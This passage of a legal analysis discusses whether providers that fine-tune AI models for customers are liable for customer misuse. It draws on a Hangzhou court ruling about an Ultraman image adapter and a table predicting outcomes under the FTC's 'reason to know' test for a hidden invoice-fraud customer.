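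A Chinese case comes closest to a fine-tuning provider's situation, although it concerned pictures. A platform in Hangzhou let users train adapters on images they uploaded and share the results. Some users trained one on Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and others used it to make new pictures of him. In 2024 a Hangzhou court held that the platform had helped its users infringe copyright, and a higher court upheld the decision. Although users had chosen the images, the courts found the platform should have known about the infringement, because the character was famous and the platform displayed the adapter and pictures made with it. The award was only 30,000 yuan, about $4,000.

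The Hangzhou platform could see the infringement on its own website. The provider of a private text model can see less, and how much it knows depends largely on how closely it looks. The following table takes a customer who is secretly running an invoice fraud and applies the FTC's test of whether the provider knew or had reason to know. The results are predictions, since no court has decided such a case.

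| What the provider has seen | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A stated purpose of "supplier correspondence" and an ordinary-looking file | Not liable |
| An automatic alert that nobody reviewed | Uncertain; depends on how reliable such alerts are |
| A file that an employee read and recognised as false invoices | Liable if it continues the job |
| Complaints from victims about a model it still hosts | Liable if it keeps the model running |
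| Fraudulent examples that its own engineers wrote | Liable as a participant |

The second row is the hardest. If only about a fifth of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, one alert is weak evidence that a customer is a criminal, but ten alerts about the same customer are much stronger. A provider that set up a filter and then ignored it would also look worse in court than one would expect from the percentages alone.

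This gives providers an awkward incentive not to inspect their customers' files, since a plaintiff would then have less actual knowledge to prove. Thinking Machines Lab has a right to monitor but no duty to do so, so it can decide how much to learn. But "reason to know" also covers obvious warning signs, which makes deliberate blindness risky. Asking every customer to describe the model's purpose would be a simple precaution. The provider could refuse a bad job if the customer answered honestly, and a false answer would help show that the customer had deceived it.

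A legal duty to take reasonable care would reduce a provider's incentive to stay ignorant, because a court could consider what checks the provider should have made as well as what it knew. The Senate draft that Stan describes includes a duty of care for AI companies. How Congress defines an AI company would determine whether that duty covers a company that only fine-tunes other developers' models.
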